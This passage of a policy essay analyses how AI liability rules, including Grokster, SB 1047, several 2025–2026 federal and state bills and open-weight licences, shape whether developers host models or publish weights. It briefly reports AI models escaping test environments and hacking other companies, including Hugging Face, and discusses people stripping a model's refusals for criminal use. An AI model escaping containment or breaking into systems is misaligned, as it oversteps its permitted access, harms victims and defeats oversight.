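### A rule based on intent

Film and music companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, which made a similar file-sharing program called Morpheus. A trial judge ruled for Grokster and StreamCast in 2003, noting that users could keep sharing files even if both companies shut down every computer they controlled. An appeals court upheld the ruling.

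In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. It held that a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. The Court relied heavily on the companies' own words. StreamCast had drafted an advertisement that read, "When the lights went off at Napster ... where did the users go?" Its chief technology officer had written that the goal was to get sued, because that was the best way to get into the news.

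The Court found further evidence of intent in the companies' design and business. Neither had tried to filter out protected songs, and both sold advertising that earned more as people copied more. Neither fact would have been enough alone. A company with the same software, a lawful purpose and no such documents might well have won. Grokster closed later that year, and in 2006 the trial court found that StreamCast had induced infringement (Seltzer, 2006). In *Internet Law 2006*, Seltzer asked her students whether moving to a decentralised design after Napster was a sign of bad intent or sensible risk management. Under the Supreme Court's rule it could be either, depending on the evidence.

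The Court went further in March 2026, in a case about an internet provider that kept serving customers after learning that they had copied music. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement, which means helping someone else infringe, now requires intent, and that knowing about the infringement is no longer enough. A claimant can prove intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. The decision was unanimous, but Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that other forms of liability for helping infringers should remain available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

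This gives a company less reason to avoid control or knowledge, since neither makes it a contributory infringer. Napster could probably still lose on vicarious infringement, a separate ground that applies when a company profits from copying that it has the right and ability to stop.

An intent rule would do little about most harm from AI. Z.ai presumably didn't want anyone to rob the accounting firm, so under such a rule it would owe nothing whether it hosted GLM-5.3 or published the weights. The hypothetical developer would therefore release the weights, as it would with no liability.

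The rule would be more useful against people who alter published models. Someone who removes GLM-5.3's refusals and advertises the result to hackers is in much the same position as StreamCast, and the advertisement would be the best evidence against them.

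## Proposed AI liability laws and their treatment of released weights

A legislature writing an AI liability law has to decide whether a developer is responsible for copies of its model that other people have altered. California's legislature faced that choice in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but later bills have addressed the same problems.

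### California's SB 1047

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This duty extended to versions that other people derived from the model. The developer could not offer the model to the public at all if there was an unreasonable risk that it or one of those versions would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

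That last rule would have settled the disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan for the largest harms, because it would have required a court to examine both the decision to publish and the testing before it. Injured people couldn't sue under the bill, but the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation. The accounting firm's $5 million loss would have been far too small to count as a critical harm.

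Open-model developers objected to the bill's treatment of derived versions and to its requirement that a developer be able to shut its model down completely. The early wording seemed to include copies on other people's machines, which a developer could not shut down after publishing the weights. The final version covered only training and copies that the developer controlled. A developer hosting its model would therefore have had to maintain the ability to shut it down, but the requirement would have covered little of the use of a model whose weights had been published.

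Under the final bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million of computing would have become the developer of a new model, and responsible for it. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing, so the original developer would still have had to guard against it.

California's SB 1047 might well have stopped some open-weight releases, because a court could have decided that reasonable care meant not publishing a sufficiently dangerous model. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) goes further, saying the bill imposed duties that open-weight frontier models could not satisfy, because a developer can't patch downloaded copies or prevent their misuse. That claim is too strong for the final text, since legislators replaced a requirement of "reasonable assurance" with one of reasonable care in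 August 2024, and reasonable care doesn't require the impossible.

Newsom gave different reasons for the veto. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### Openness that creates evidence

Nobel and colleagues think existing law rewards the wrong kind of openness. A developer can publish or withhold many parts of an AI system, including its weights, training data, standing instructions, logs and safety evaluations. Publishing the evaluations helps outsiders check the system but also gives claimants written evidence. A developer that publishes the weights can argue that nobody could have built safeguards that users couldn't remove. Nobel and colleagues conclude that releasing weights, which can't be undone, "may carry the least legal risk".

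"May" matters here because, on Ramakrishnan's view of negligence, a court could treat the release itself as careless. The contrast with safety evaluations is still persuasive, since Z.ai might worry more about a claimant reading its internal tests of GLM-5.3 than about the weights it has already released.

Nobel and colleagues want the law to penalise reckless distribution of dangerous components and to protect developers that publish information needed for audits. They also want it to recognise partial arrangements, such as letting auditors inspect training data that the developer doesn't publish. They warn that broader liability could force out volunteer projects that can't afford a lawsuit and leave the field to large companies.

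They also consider duties for other parties. A court could hold a website that stores weights liable for misuse it could have foreseen and prevented. This would give the accounting firm a defendant it could find, but the website might then refuse to store useful models. Businesses that deploy open models could have a "duty to inquire", which would not stop the thief but would require them to read a model's documentation and vulnerability reports before relying on it. A hospital would have to inquire more thoroughly than a games company.

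### Federal bills on lawsuits

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. The developer would also be liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous, even if it had been careful.

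The bill counts financial injury as harm, which would remove an obstacle the accounting firm faces under both American negligence law and the EU directive. The firm would still have to show that GLM-5.3 was defective and that the thief had used it. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would help the firm start a case against Z.ai but not collect damages.

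The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for free or open releases. A deployer that substantially modifies or intentionally misuses a system takes on a developer's liability. Somebody who stripped out GLM-5.3's refusals and offered the modified model to others would probably fall under this rule. Z.ai could argue that responsibility had passed to that person. The accounting firm could reply, as under the EU directive, that the weak refusals were themselves a defect.

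Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead reduce liability. It would give developers a safe harbour when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their model to serve a client and the model makes a mistake. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical documentation and tell professionals about the model's known limits. They would lose the protection if they were reckless or didn't update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes the bill as offering limited liability in return for transparency.

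Under the RISE Act, if the accounting firm used GLM-5.3 to prepare a tax return and the model misread a rule, the client could sue the firm but not Z.ai. The Act's safe harbour would not cover the theft, because the thief was not a professional serving a client.

Open-weight developers could meet most of the RISE Act's conditions, since they can update a model's documentation even when they can't update downloaded copies. However, they would learn of new failures more slowly than a host would, and their documentation might not describe a model that a hospital had fine-tuned. The safe harbour is still roughly neutral between hosting and release, whereas one that required developers to correct every copy would favour hosting.

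Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their AI agents and make it easier for third parties to sue, Nicholas Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The accounting firm is such a third party, but its position would depend on whose agent had attacked it. An agent that Z.ai hosts is plainly Z.ai's, but a court might decide that an agent the thief built from downloaded weights was the thief's own. If the law covered only agents that a developer operates, developers would have another reason to publish weights and let others operate them.

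Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by senators to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse. Criminal liability would particularly affect a developer with few assets, because its managers could go to prison for a loss that the company could never pay.

### The Senate duty-of-care talks

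In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on a bill that would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It seems the government, rather than injured people, would enforce this duty of care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps.

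Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to face a difficult path but considered it the one most likely to produce action that year.

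A power to block release works well for open-weight models because it applies before publication, when the government can still prevent any copies from spreading. But the bill would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities, and Stan names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If "most advanced" means close to the best current model, open-weight models that trail by several months might never be covered, even when they have all the capabilities that worried legislators a year earlier. A fixed capability threshold would eventually cover them.

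The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Most claims against developers rest on state tort law, so the wording of the override clause could matter more than the new duty. If the clause displaced ordinary negligence claims and created no federal right to sue, the accounting firm would have no case against Z.ai, whether Z.ai hosted the model or released its weights.

### The House drafts

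The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft from June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's main sponsors were Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that they introduced its core, the rules on frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

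The June draft is mostly about reporting and audits, but two of its provisions affect liability. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, independent organisations would audit large developers twice a year and would be shielded from liability. Without the shield, an auditor might refuse to approve any release of weights, since nobody could correct a mistaken approval afterwards. But the shield also weakens an auditor's incentive to reject a dangerous release.

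The draft also authorises penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas comparable state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million. A host that took 30 days to correct a violation could owe $30 million. For released weights, the penalty might be small if the violation ended when the developer took down its download page, but the developer could not stop the penalty from growing if the violation lasted as long as copies circulated.

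The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists "material modification" among the terms the draft defines. Such a definition can serve the same purpose as SB 1047's $10 million threshold if it determines when an altered model becomes a new one.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, released a discussion draft on 2 December. The Act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also let the government impose civil penalties and use an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

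Critics say the draft would hold developers responsible for versions of their models that other people later fine-tune. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, presents the sponsors' case but mentions neither fine-tuning nor released weights. Jacobs argues that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy says developers should show, with an outside check, that they have done due diligence before their models are widely used. Beyer invited further comments on the proposal.

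The critics' claim could refer to a law that requires a developer to test, before release, what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals. A developer can meet this duty, which ends at release. The claim could also refer to a law that penalises the developer whenever a version modified by others causes harm, which would amount to strict liability for their work. The sponsors' argument about homework supports only the first duty. The final wording should specify which duty applies, because a general reference to "the model and its derivatives" could cover both.

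An emergency order could make a host switch off its model within minutes and make American websites and cloud companies remove published models, but it would not affect private copies. Unlike the June draft and the Senate proposal, the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, so a developer could also face state liability rules.

### State laws and bills

California has made it slightly easier to sue AI companies. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies equally to hosts and to developers that release weights. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that a developer could not have foreseen what a stranger would do with its system.

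California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and people injured by a violation can sue the operator for at least $1,000 per violation. A company that hosts such a chatbot counts as an operator, but a company that only publishes weights does not, even if somebody else builds a companion chatbot from them.

Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying a system with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime. If someone else uses a developer's system for a forbidden purpose, that does not in itself make the developer liable under the law. This protects both hosts and open-weight developers, but an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

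The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make a developer liable only when nobody else is at fault. It would often excuse the developer for harm done by altered copies, because anyone who removes a model's refusals can usually foresee its use in crimes and is therefore at fault. The developer would still be liable when an unaltered model caused harm by doing something nobody had asked for, whether it ran on the developer's servers or a customer's.

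Other bills would limit liability. California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

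The Illinois shield would change a rich developer's choice most. Suppose all the hypothetical developer's expected harm comes from a 1% annual chance of a disaster, which would cost $2 billion if it hosts the model and $6 billion if it releases the weights. Under strict liability, a developer with assets above $6 billion would net $60 million a year from hosting and $30 million from release, so it hosts. With the shield, it would net $80 million from hosting and $90 million from release, so it releases. A developer with assets of only $500 million already prefers release without the shield, because it would net $85 million from release and $75 million from hosting. The shield adds $5 million to each figure.

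### The Trump administration's preference for liability

President Trump has rejected new AI safety rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better. Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy all harm. It threatened unspecified consequences.

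A host can follow that instruction much more easily than a developer that has published its weights.

Legal experts doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for this role. Few precedents show how careful the developer of an AI agent must be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm.

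The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets some victims sue hackers but expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. Its hacking offences also require knowledge or intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent broke into a system without anyone telling it to. The accounting firm could sue the thief under the Act, but probably not Z.ai.

Uncertainty of this kind favours release. Suppose courts would find the hypothetical developer's hosting careful, and claimants can trace 20% of the harm from released copies. Hosting is worth 80 to the developer, and release is worth 90, less 12 if a court decides that publishing was careless. If the developer thinks that decision has a 50% chance, it values release at 84 and publishes. It would host only if it thought the chance was above about 83%. Liability rules therefore need to be clear to have much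 effect on this choice, and the administration hasn't proposed a statute that would clarify them.

### Amendments for open development

California has also shown how legislators can adjust a law that assumes a company controls its product. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes the state's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some versions have no central accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code.

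Legislators revised the law through a second bill, AB 1856, which limits it to complete operating systems and consumer apps, so it no longer applies to components. The revision also excludes those who distribute software under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater concludes that duties should match each party's actual knowledge and control, but doesn't think open projects should escape regulation altogether.

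An exclusion based on the licence would be risky in an AI liability law. When the age rules exempt a volunteer's operating system, the worst result is that some apps don't learn a user's age. The same wording in a liability law could exempt a large company that had published a model capable of attacking Firefox. The company would have had full control of the model until it published it, so even Slater's principle would support a duty to test it first.

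SB 1047's amendments followed that principle more closely. They limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled but kept the duty to take care before release.

### Five designs compared

The measures combine five basic designs. The table applies each to the hypothetical developer, assuming strict liability except where the design removes it. For the last design, suppose altered copies cause 45 of the 60 in harm from release. The figures give the value of hosting first, then the value of release.

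| Design | Example | Every loss traced | 90% of hosted and 20% of released losses traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of all forms | AI LEAD Act, for unaltered models | 60 and 30: hosts | 62 and 78: releases |
| Exemption for free release | The EU's exclusion for non-commercial software | 60 and 90: releases | 62 and 90: releases |
| Liability scaled to capability: model above the threshold | SB 1047 | 60 and 30: hosts | 62 and 78: releases |
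| Liability scaled to capability: model below the threshold | SB 1047 | 80 and 90: releases | 80 and 90: releases |
| Safe harbour for tested release: both forms pass | SB 813 | 80 and 90: releases | 80 and 90: releases |
| Safe harbour for tested release: only hosting passes | SB 813 | 80 and 30: hosts | 80 and 78: hosts |
| Responsibility shifts to whoever modifies the model | AI LEAD Act, for altered models | 60 and 75: releases | 62 and 87: releases |

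Applying the same liability rules to hosted services and released weights puts a heavier burden on hosted services in practice, because claimants can trace harm from them more easily. Scaling liability to capability spares small projects and harmless models but doesn't correct this imbalance. SB 1047 used computing power as a rough measure of capability, which becomes less accurate as developers learn to build strong models with less of it.

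A safe harbour is the only one of the five options that leads the developer to host the model when tracing is poor, and only if the test distinguishes between hosted models and released weights. Testers would have to remove the model's refusals and see what the altered version could do, since criminals will do the same. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published open weights in 2025. If testers examine only the original model, a dangerous release can pass as easily as a hosted service.

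Shifting responsibility to whoever modifies a model works well when a hospital fine-tunes it, because the hospital knows its purpose, can test the result and carries insurance, but it works badly when the modifier is anonymous or poor. A legislature could copy Florida's oil rule and make the original developer pay whatever the modifier can't. Under that rule, with every loss traced, the hypothetical developer would release the weights only if modifiers could pay for more than 30 of the 45 in harm from altered copies. If they could pay for half of it, release would be worth 52.5 to the developer, compared with 60 for hosting.

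### Free speech

A law that penalises the publication of weights may conflict with the First Amendment. In the 1990s, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged US export controls on encryption software, and a federal court held that source code was protected speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion when it decided to rehear the case.

Weights may get less constitutional protection than source code, since people don't write or read them the way they do code. Nobel and colleagues say the law on this is unclear and cite scholars on both sides. Rozenshtein, a co-author, has argued elsewhere that there is no general constitutional right to distribute weights. Michael Paradis, a lawyer, has argued that courts should apply their most demanding test to laws aimed at large language models. A rule requiring reasonable care from anyone who offers a dangerous model, in whatever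 form, would probably be easier to defend than one that singled out the publication of weights.

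## What has driven AI developers' release decisions

AI developers usually explain their decisions about weights in terms of access, competition and safety, and seldom mention lawsuits. Their silence is weak evidence that lawsuits don't worry them, because a company that admitted to publishing weights to avoid liability would give claimants the kind of document that hurt StreamCast in *Grokster*. Developers' actions are more informative, especially when a developer changes its release policy while the law stays much the same, or when two developers facing similar law choose differently.

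### Meta changes course twice

In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a business reason for publishing the weights of its Llama models. He wrote that Meta must avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. He also pointed out that Meta didn't sell access to its models, so giving them away didn't reduce its sales.

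Mark Zuckerberg's tone had changed by July 2025, when he warned that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society" (Fortune (2025)) and said Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta's business changed too. Its new research group began to favour models that it could keep private and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026).

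Meta gets data as well as fees from hosting its model. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a version of the service that costs $0.10 per million input tokens (pieces of text), less than a tenth of the standard price, in exchange for letting Meta train future models on what customers type and what the model answers. Meta does not get this data from copies that run on other people's machines.

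In August 2026, Zuckerberg promised that Meta would publish weights again. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he presented this as a way to challenge Chinese open-weight models and stop a few companies from controlling powerful AI. Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and win political support. According to TechCentral.ie, flexible American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

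Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open that October but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, private. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said Meta generally holds back its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

Liability poorly explains why Meta moved to a closed model and then returned to open weights. Lawsuits over hosted chatbots multiplied after the Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, which gave Meta a reason to prefer releasing weights, yet its next major model was closed. That decision fits better with Meta starting to charge for access, and the return to open weights fits with Chinese competition. When Zuckerberg asked Washington to remove legal barriers, he did not ask for protection from injury claims. The barriers he named concerned training data and distillation,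 which means training one model on another's answers (eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*).

Wang's "security" might still cover some fear of lawsuits. Meta has also become more careful about showing its precautions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta released its newest Llama models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it said the model had extra safety training and met the framework's thresholds, and it promised a full evaluation report (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Such a record would help Meta defend against a negligence claim, but it also answers critics and regulators, so we can't tell from it whether Meta had lawsuits, critics or regulators in mind.

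### Similar law, different choices

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and face the same courts. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss. It said it wanted to help developers who couldn't afford hosted models and to offer an American alternative for others to build on. It had delayed the release to run more safety tests, and Altman noted that weights can't be pulled back once they are released.

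Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models may be riskier because developers can't easily guard or monitor them and can't withdraw them. He worries most about biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years.

Amodei also called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. By that reasoning, Anthropic could publish an old, weak version of Claude, but it hasn't. Concern about misuse is therefore unlikely to be its only reason for withholding weights. Competitors might learn something about its methods from old weights, and even a weak free Claude could take some customers from Anthropic, which depends on selling access.

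Among Chinese companies, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Alibaba has kept those of Qwen4-Max private. Foreign claimants would find either company hard to sue, and Chinese policy encourages both to release open models. Alibaba has more to lose abroad, including a New York share listing, but it has still published the weights of many other Qwen models.

The companies' commercial positions explain the difference better. After Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2, in 2025, one of its engineers wrote that the company wanted to make its name, get technical help from outsiders and hold itself to a higher standard. Alibaba was already well known and could sell its best model through its large cloud business.

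Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba have all published weaker models while hosting stronger ones. A developer would do this whether it wanted revenue, feared misuse or feared lawsuits, because its best model earns the most and can do the most harm. These comparisons make it likely that liability has had little influence on which companies publish weights, but they can't be used to estimate how many more strong models the companies would publish without liability, because none of them has faced that choice.

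### What the licences reveal

Developers show more concern about legal risk in their contracts than in their announcements.

| Clause | What it covers | Effect on an injured stranger |
|---|---|---|
| "As is" disclaimer | The user gets no promise that the model works or suits a purpose | None |
| Limit on damages | The user can recover little or nothing from the developer | None |
| Use restriction | The developer can end the licence of a user who breaks the rules, or sue | It may help show that the developer foresaw the misuse |
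| Indemnity from the user | The user must cover certain claims that others bring against the developer | The stranger can still sue the developer, which may recover the money from the user |
| Indemnity from the host | The host covers certain claims against a business customer, mostly over copyright | Usually none, unless the stranger's claim is about copyright |
| Regional exclusion | People in a named region get no permission to use the model | None, wherever the stranger lives |

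The licence for Amuse, an image program from the small developer TensorStack, gives no warranty and excludes all damages from use or misuse "to the maximum extent permitted by law". That limit matters because many legal systems don't let a company exclude liability for carelessly injuring its own customers. Apache 2.0, the standard software licence that covers gpt-oss, has similar terms.

A licence can't remove the legal claim of someone who never accepted it. The licence for FLUX.1 dev, an image model on Hugging Face, applies to anyone who downloads, uses or distributes the model or makes a new version of it. Similar terms for GLM-5.3 would bind the thief in the Firefox example but not the accounting firm.

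Use restrictions have been hard to enforce even against users who accepted them. BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, wrote an early model licence that bans certain harmful uses and requires anyone who shares the model to pass the bans on. Meta's Llama licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used a Llama model. Özcan and colleagues conclude that governments should worry more about who can obtain the weights than about what the licence forbids.

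An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Developers tend to give indemnities to customers of hosted models and require them from users of downloadable ones. Under Meta's Llama licence, users indemnify Meta against claims arising from their work with the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise to defend paying business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. They make exceptions, for example when the customer meant to infringe or switched off the filters.

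IBM publishes its Granite models for free under Apache 2.0, but indemnifies customers who use them through its paid platform. The weights can be identical, so the indemnity must reflect the customer's payments and IBM's control over the service.

These promises make hosting more attractive to cautious businesses, and therefore more valuable to the developer. But they mostly cover copyright and similar claims. If the thief had used a coding app built on a hosted model, and the accounting firm sued the app's maker, a standard copyright indemnity would not cover the stolen $5 million.

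### Keeping European users out

Regional exclusions are the clearest sign that law has affected who may use released weights. Meta's licences for the image-reading Llama 3.2 models and for Llama 4 gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although they could still use products others built with the models. Tencent, a Chinese company, has excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from several of its model licences.

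Liability for injuries was probably not Meta's main reason for excluding Europe. The company blamed unpredictable European regulation, after a dispute over whether data protection law allowed it to train models on Europeans' posts. The exclusion would also be a poor defence against injury claims, since the weights can reach Europe anyway.

Meta later offered Europeans a hosted model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives 8 April 2026 as the date it placed the model on the EU market, the same day it announced the model. By then, two years had passed since the data dispute began, and both the model and Meta's business had changed, so the release does not by itself show that European law favours hosting.

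### What companies told legislators

Companies talk about liability more openly when they want to change a bill. In 2024, Meta told California's legislators that SB 1047 would endanger open-source models and objected to being held responsible for what others did with them. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Anthropic asked for fewer rules that applied before any harm occurred and more emphasis on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. It later wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

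These positions mostly suited the companies' businesses, since Meta released downloadable weights and Anthropic did not. OpenAI's prediction that companies would leave California was also weak, because the bill would have covered companies that did business in the state wherever they were based, so leaving would not have helped them avoid it much.

Governor Newsom's veto left the predictions untested. California then passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026, and Meta published Muse Spark Open that October. These requirements evidently didn't stop the release, but a duty to take care, backed by large penalties, might have.

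According to Slater, open-source developers similarly warned that the burden of age rules for operating systems could stop small projects from serving users in the states concerned. Legislators exempted them, so the warning was never tested. In the oil industry, where the law did change, predictions that large companies would hand their shipping to small operators proved wrong.

### The 2026 open-weights letter

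In July 2026, US officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. In response, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, free customers from dependence on one supplier and help defenders find flaws, and warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

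A company's source of revenue helps predict its position on open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia, for instance, signed a letter supporting open-weight AI, and it sells chips, so it gains from every extra model that needs them. Google and OpenAI also signed, a few days late, although they mostly sell access to closed models. Anthropic was then the only frontier developer to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Signing a letter is easy, so Google's and OpenAI's signatures are weaker evidence of their plans than their decisions to keep models private.

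An incident that same month provides some evidence for the claim about defenders. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so the company used open models on its own machines. This shows that defenders sometimes need open weights, but not that they gain more from them than attackers do. Anthropic doubts that they do and wants developers to test this before release.

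The prediction that restricting the publication of weights would move innovation overseas can't be checked yet, because the United States hasn't imposed such a restriction. Chinese companies came to dominate open-weight models without one, so their lead isn't evidence for the prediction.

The letter doesn't mention liability. The signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and damages fit that description well, since courts award them only after someone has suffered a loss. The signatories also concede that modified versions of released weights "are difficult to trace or reverse". If an altered copy of Muse Spark Open hurts someone, the victim's lawyers could quote that concession to show that Meta knew the risk.

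### How to measure the effect

No study has measured the effect of liability rules on whether developers host a model or release its weights. Jamison and Yu estimated the benefits of openness from developers' choices, but not how the law affects those choices.

A proper test of whether liability rules influence release decisions would need a legal change that affected some developers but not similar ones. Suppose the affected developers released the weights of 60% of their new models before the change and 40% after it, while the share among the others fell from 60% to 55%. The best estimate of the law's effect would be the difference between the two falls, which is 15 percentage points. The figures for New York car leasing allow this kind of comparison with the rest of the country.

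There are far fewer AI developers than there were car buyers in New York. If five developers in the affected group release one model each, one company changing its decision moves the share of the group's models released as downloadable weights by 20 percentage points. Researchers could learn more from the same companies by also recording how long each waits between offering a hosted model and publishing its weights, and which regions its licence excludes.

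A state law is a poor test of whether liability affects release decisions because it usually applies according to where a model is used or does harm. A Texan developer whose weights can be downloaded in California may face the same claims as a Californian one, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. A law that applies only above a certain model size or training cost would be a better test, since researchers could compare models just above and just below the threshold. Developers might train slightly smaller models to stay below it, which would also be evidence that the law influenced them.

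*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act spares genuinely open-source models some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If the exemption matters to developers, models just below that threshold should have their weights published more often than models just above it.

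Kitson links Muse Spark Open to the exemption, but Meta didn't give this as a reason, and the model may not qualify. Its licence includes commercial terms, whereas the Act requires a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution. The model uses 42 billion parameters (another name for weights) at a time, so by a common rule of thumb it would exceed the Act's training-compute threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for one Llama 4 model. In any case, the exemption concerns paperwork, so a developer's response to it would be weak evidence of how that developer would respond to paying damages.

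The EU's new product liability directive is a better candidate for testing whether liability affects release decisions, because it deals directly with damages and exempts non-commercial open-source software. Researchers could compare companies' releases with those of universities and other non-commercial groups, before and after the rules begin to apply on 9 December 2026. If companies began to exclude European users from their licences and the non-commercial groups did not, liability would be a plausible cause.

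Even this test has problems. Universities rarely build models as strong as those of companies. The European Commission also gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act only in August 2026, so a change in companies' behaviour might be a response to that law or to the directive. Companies may also have acted before the directive's start date. Meta and Moonshot both published weights in the two months before it. Fear of the new rules could explain that timing, but developers now release new models every few months anyway.

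## What each form of deployment means for oversight

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it gave up most of its ability to check how people used the model, while outside researchers became able to examine it. Other forms of deployment divide oversight differently among the developer, the state, independent researchers and the people a model injures. A developer can also restrict a model to its own staff instead of hosting or releasing it, and liability may push it toward that choice.

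| Who is checking | Hosted service | Released weights | In-house use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | It can watch requests and stop them | It hears about misuse from other people | It can watch everything, but it is checking itself |
| The state | It can order one company to act | It can order the developer to act before release, but afterwards many people hold copies | It knows mainly what the company reports |
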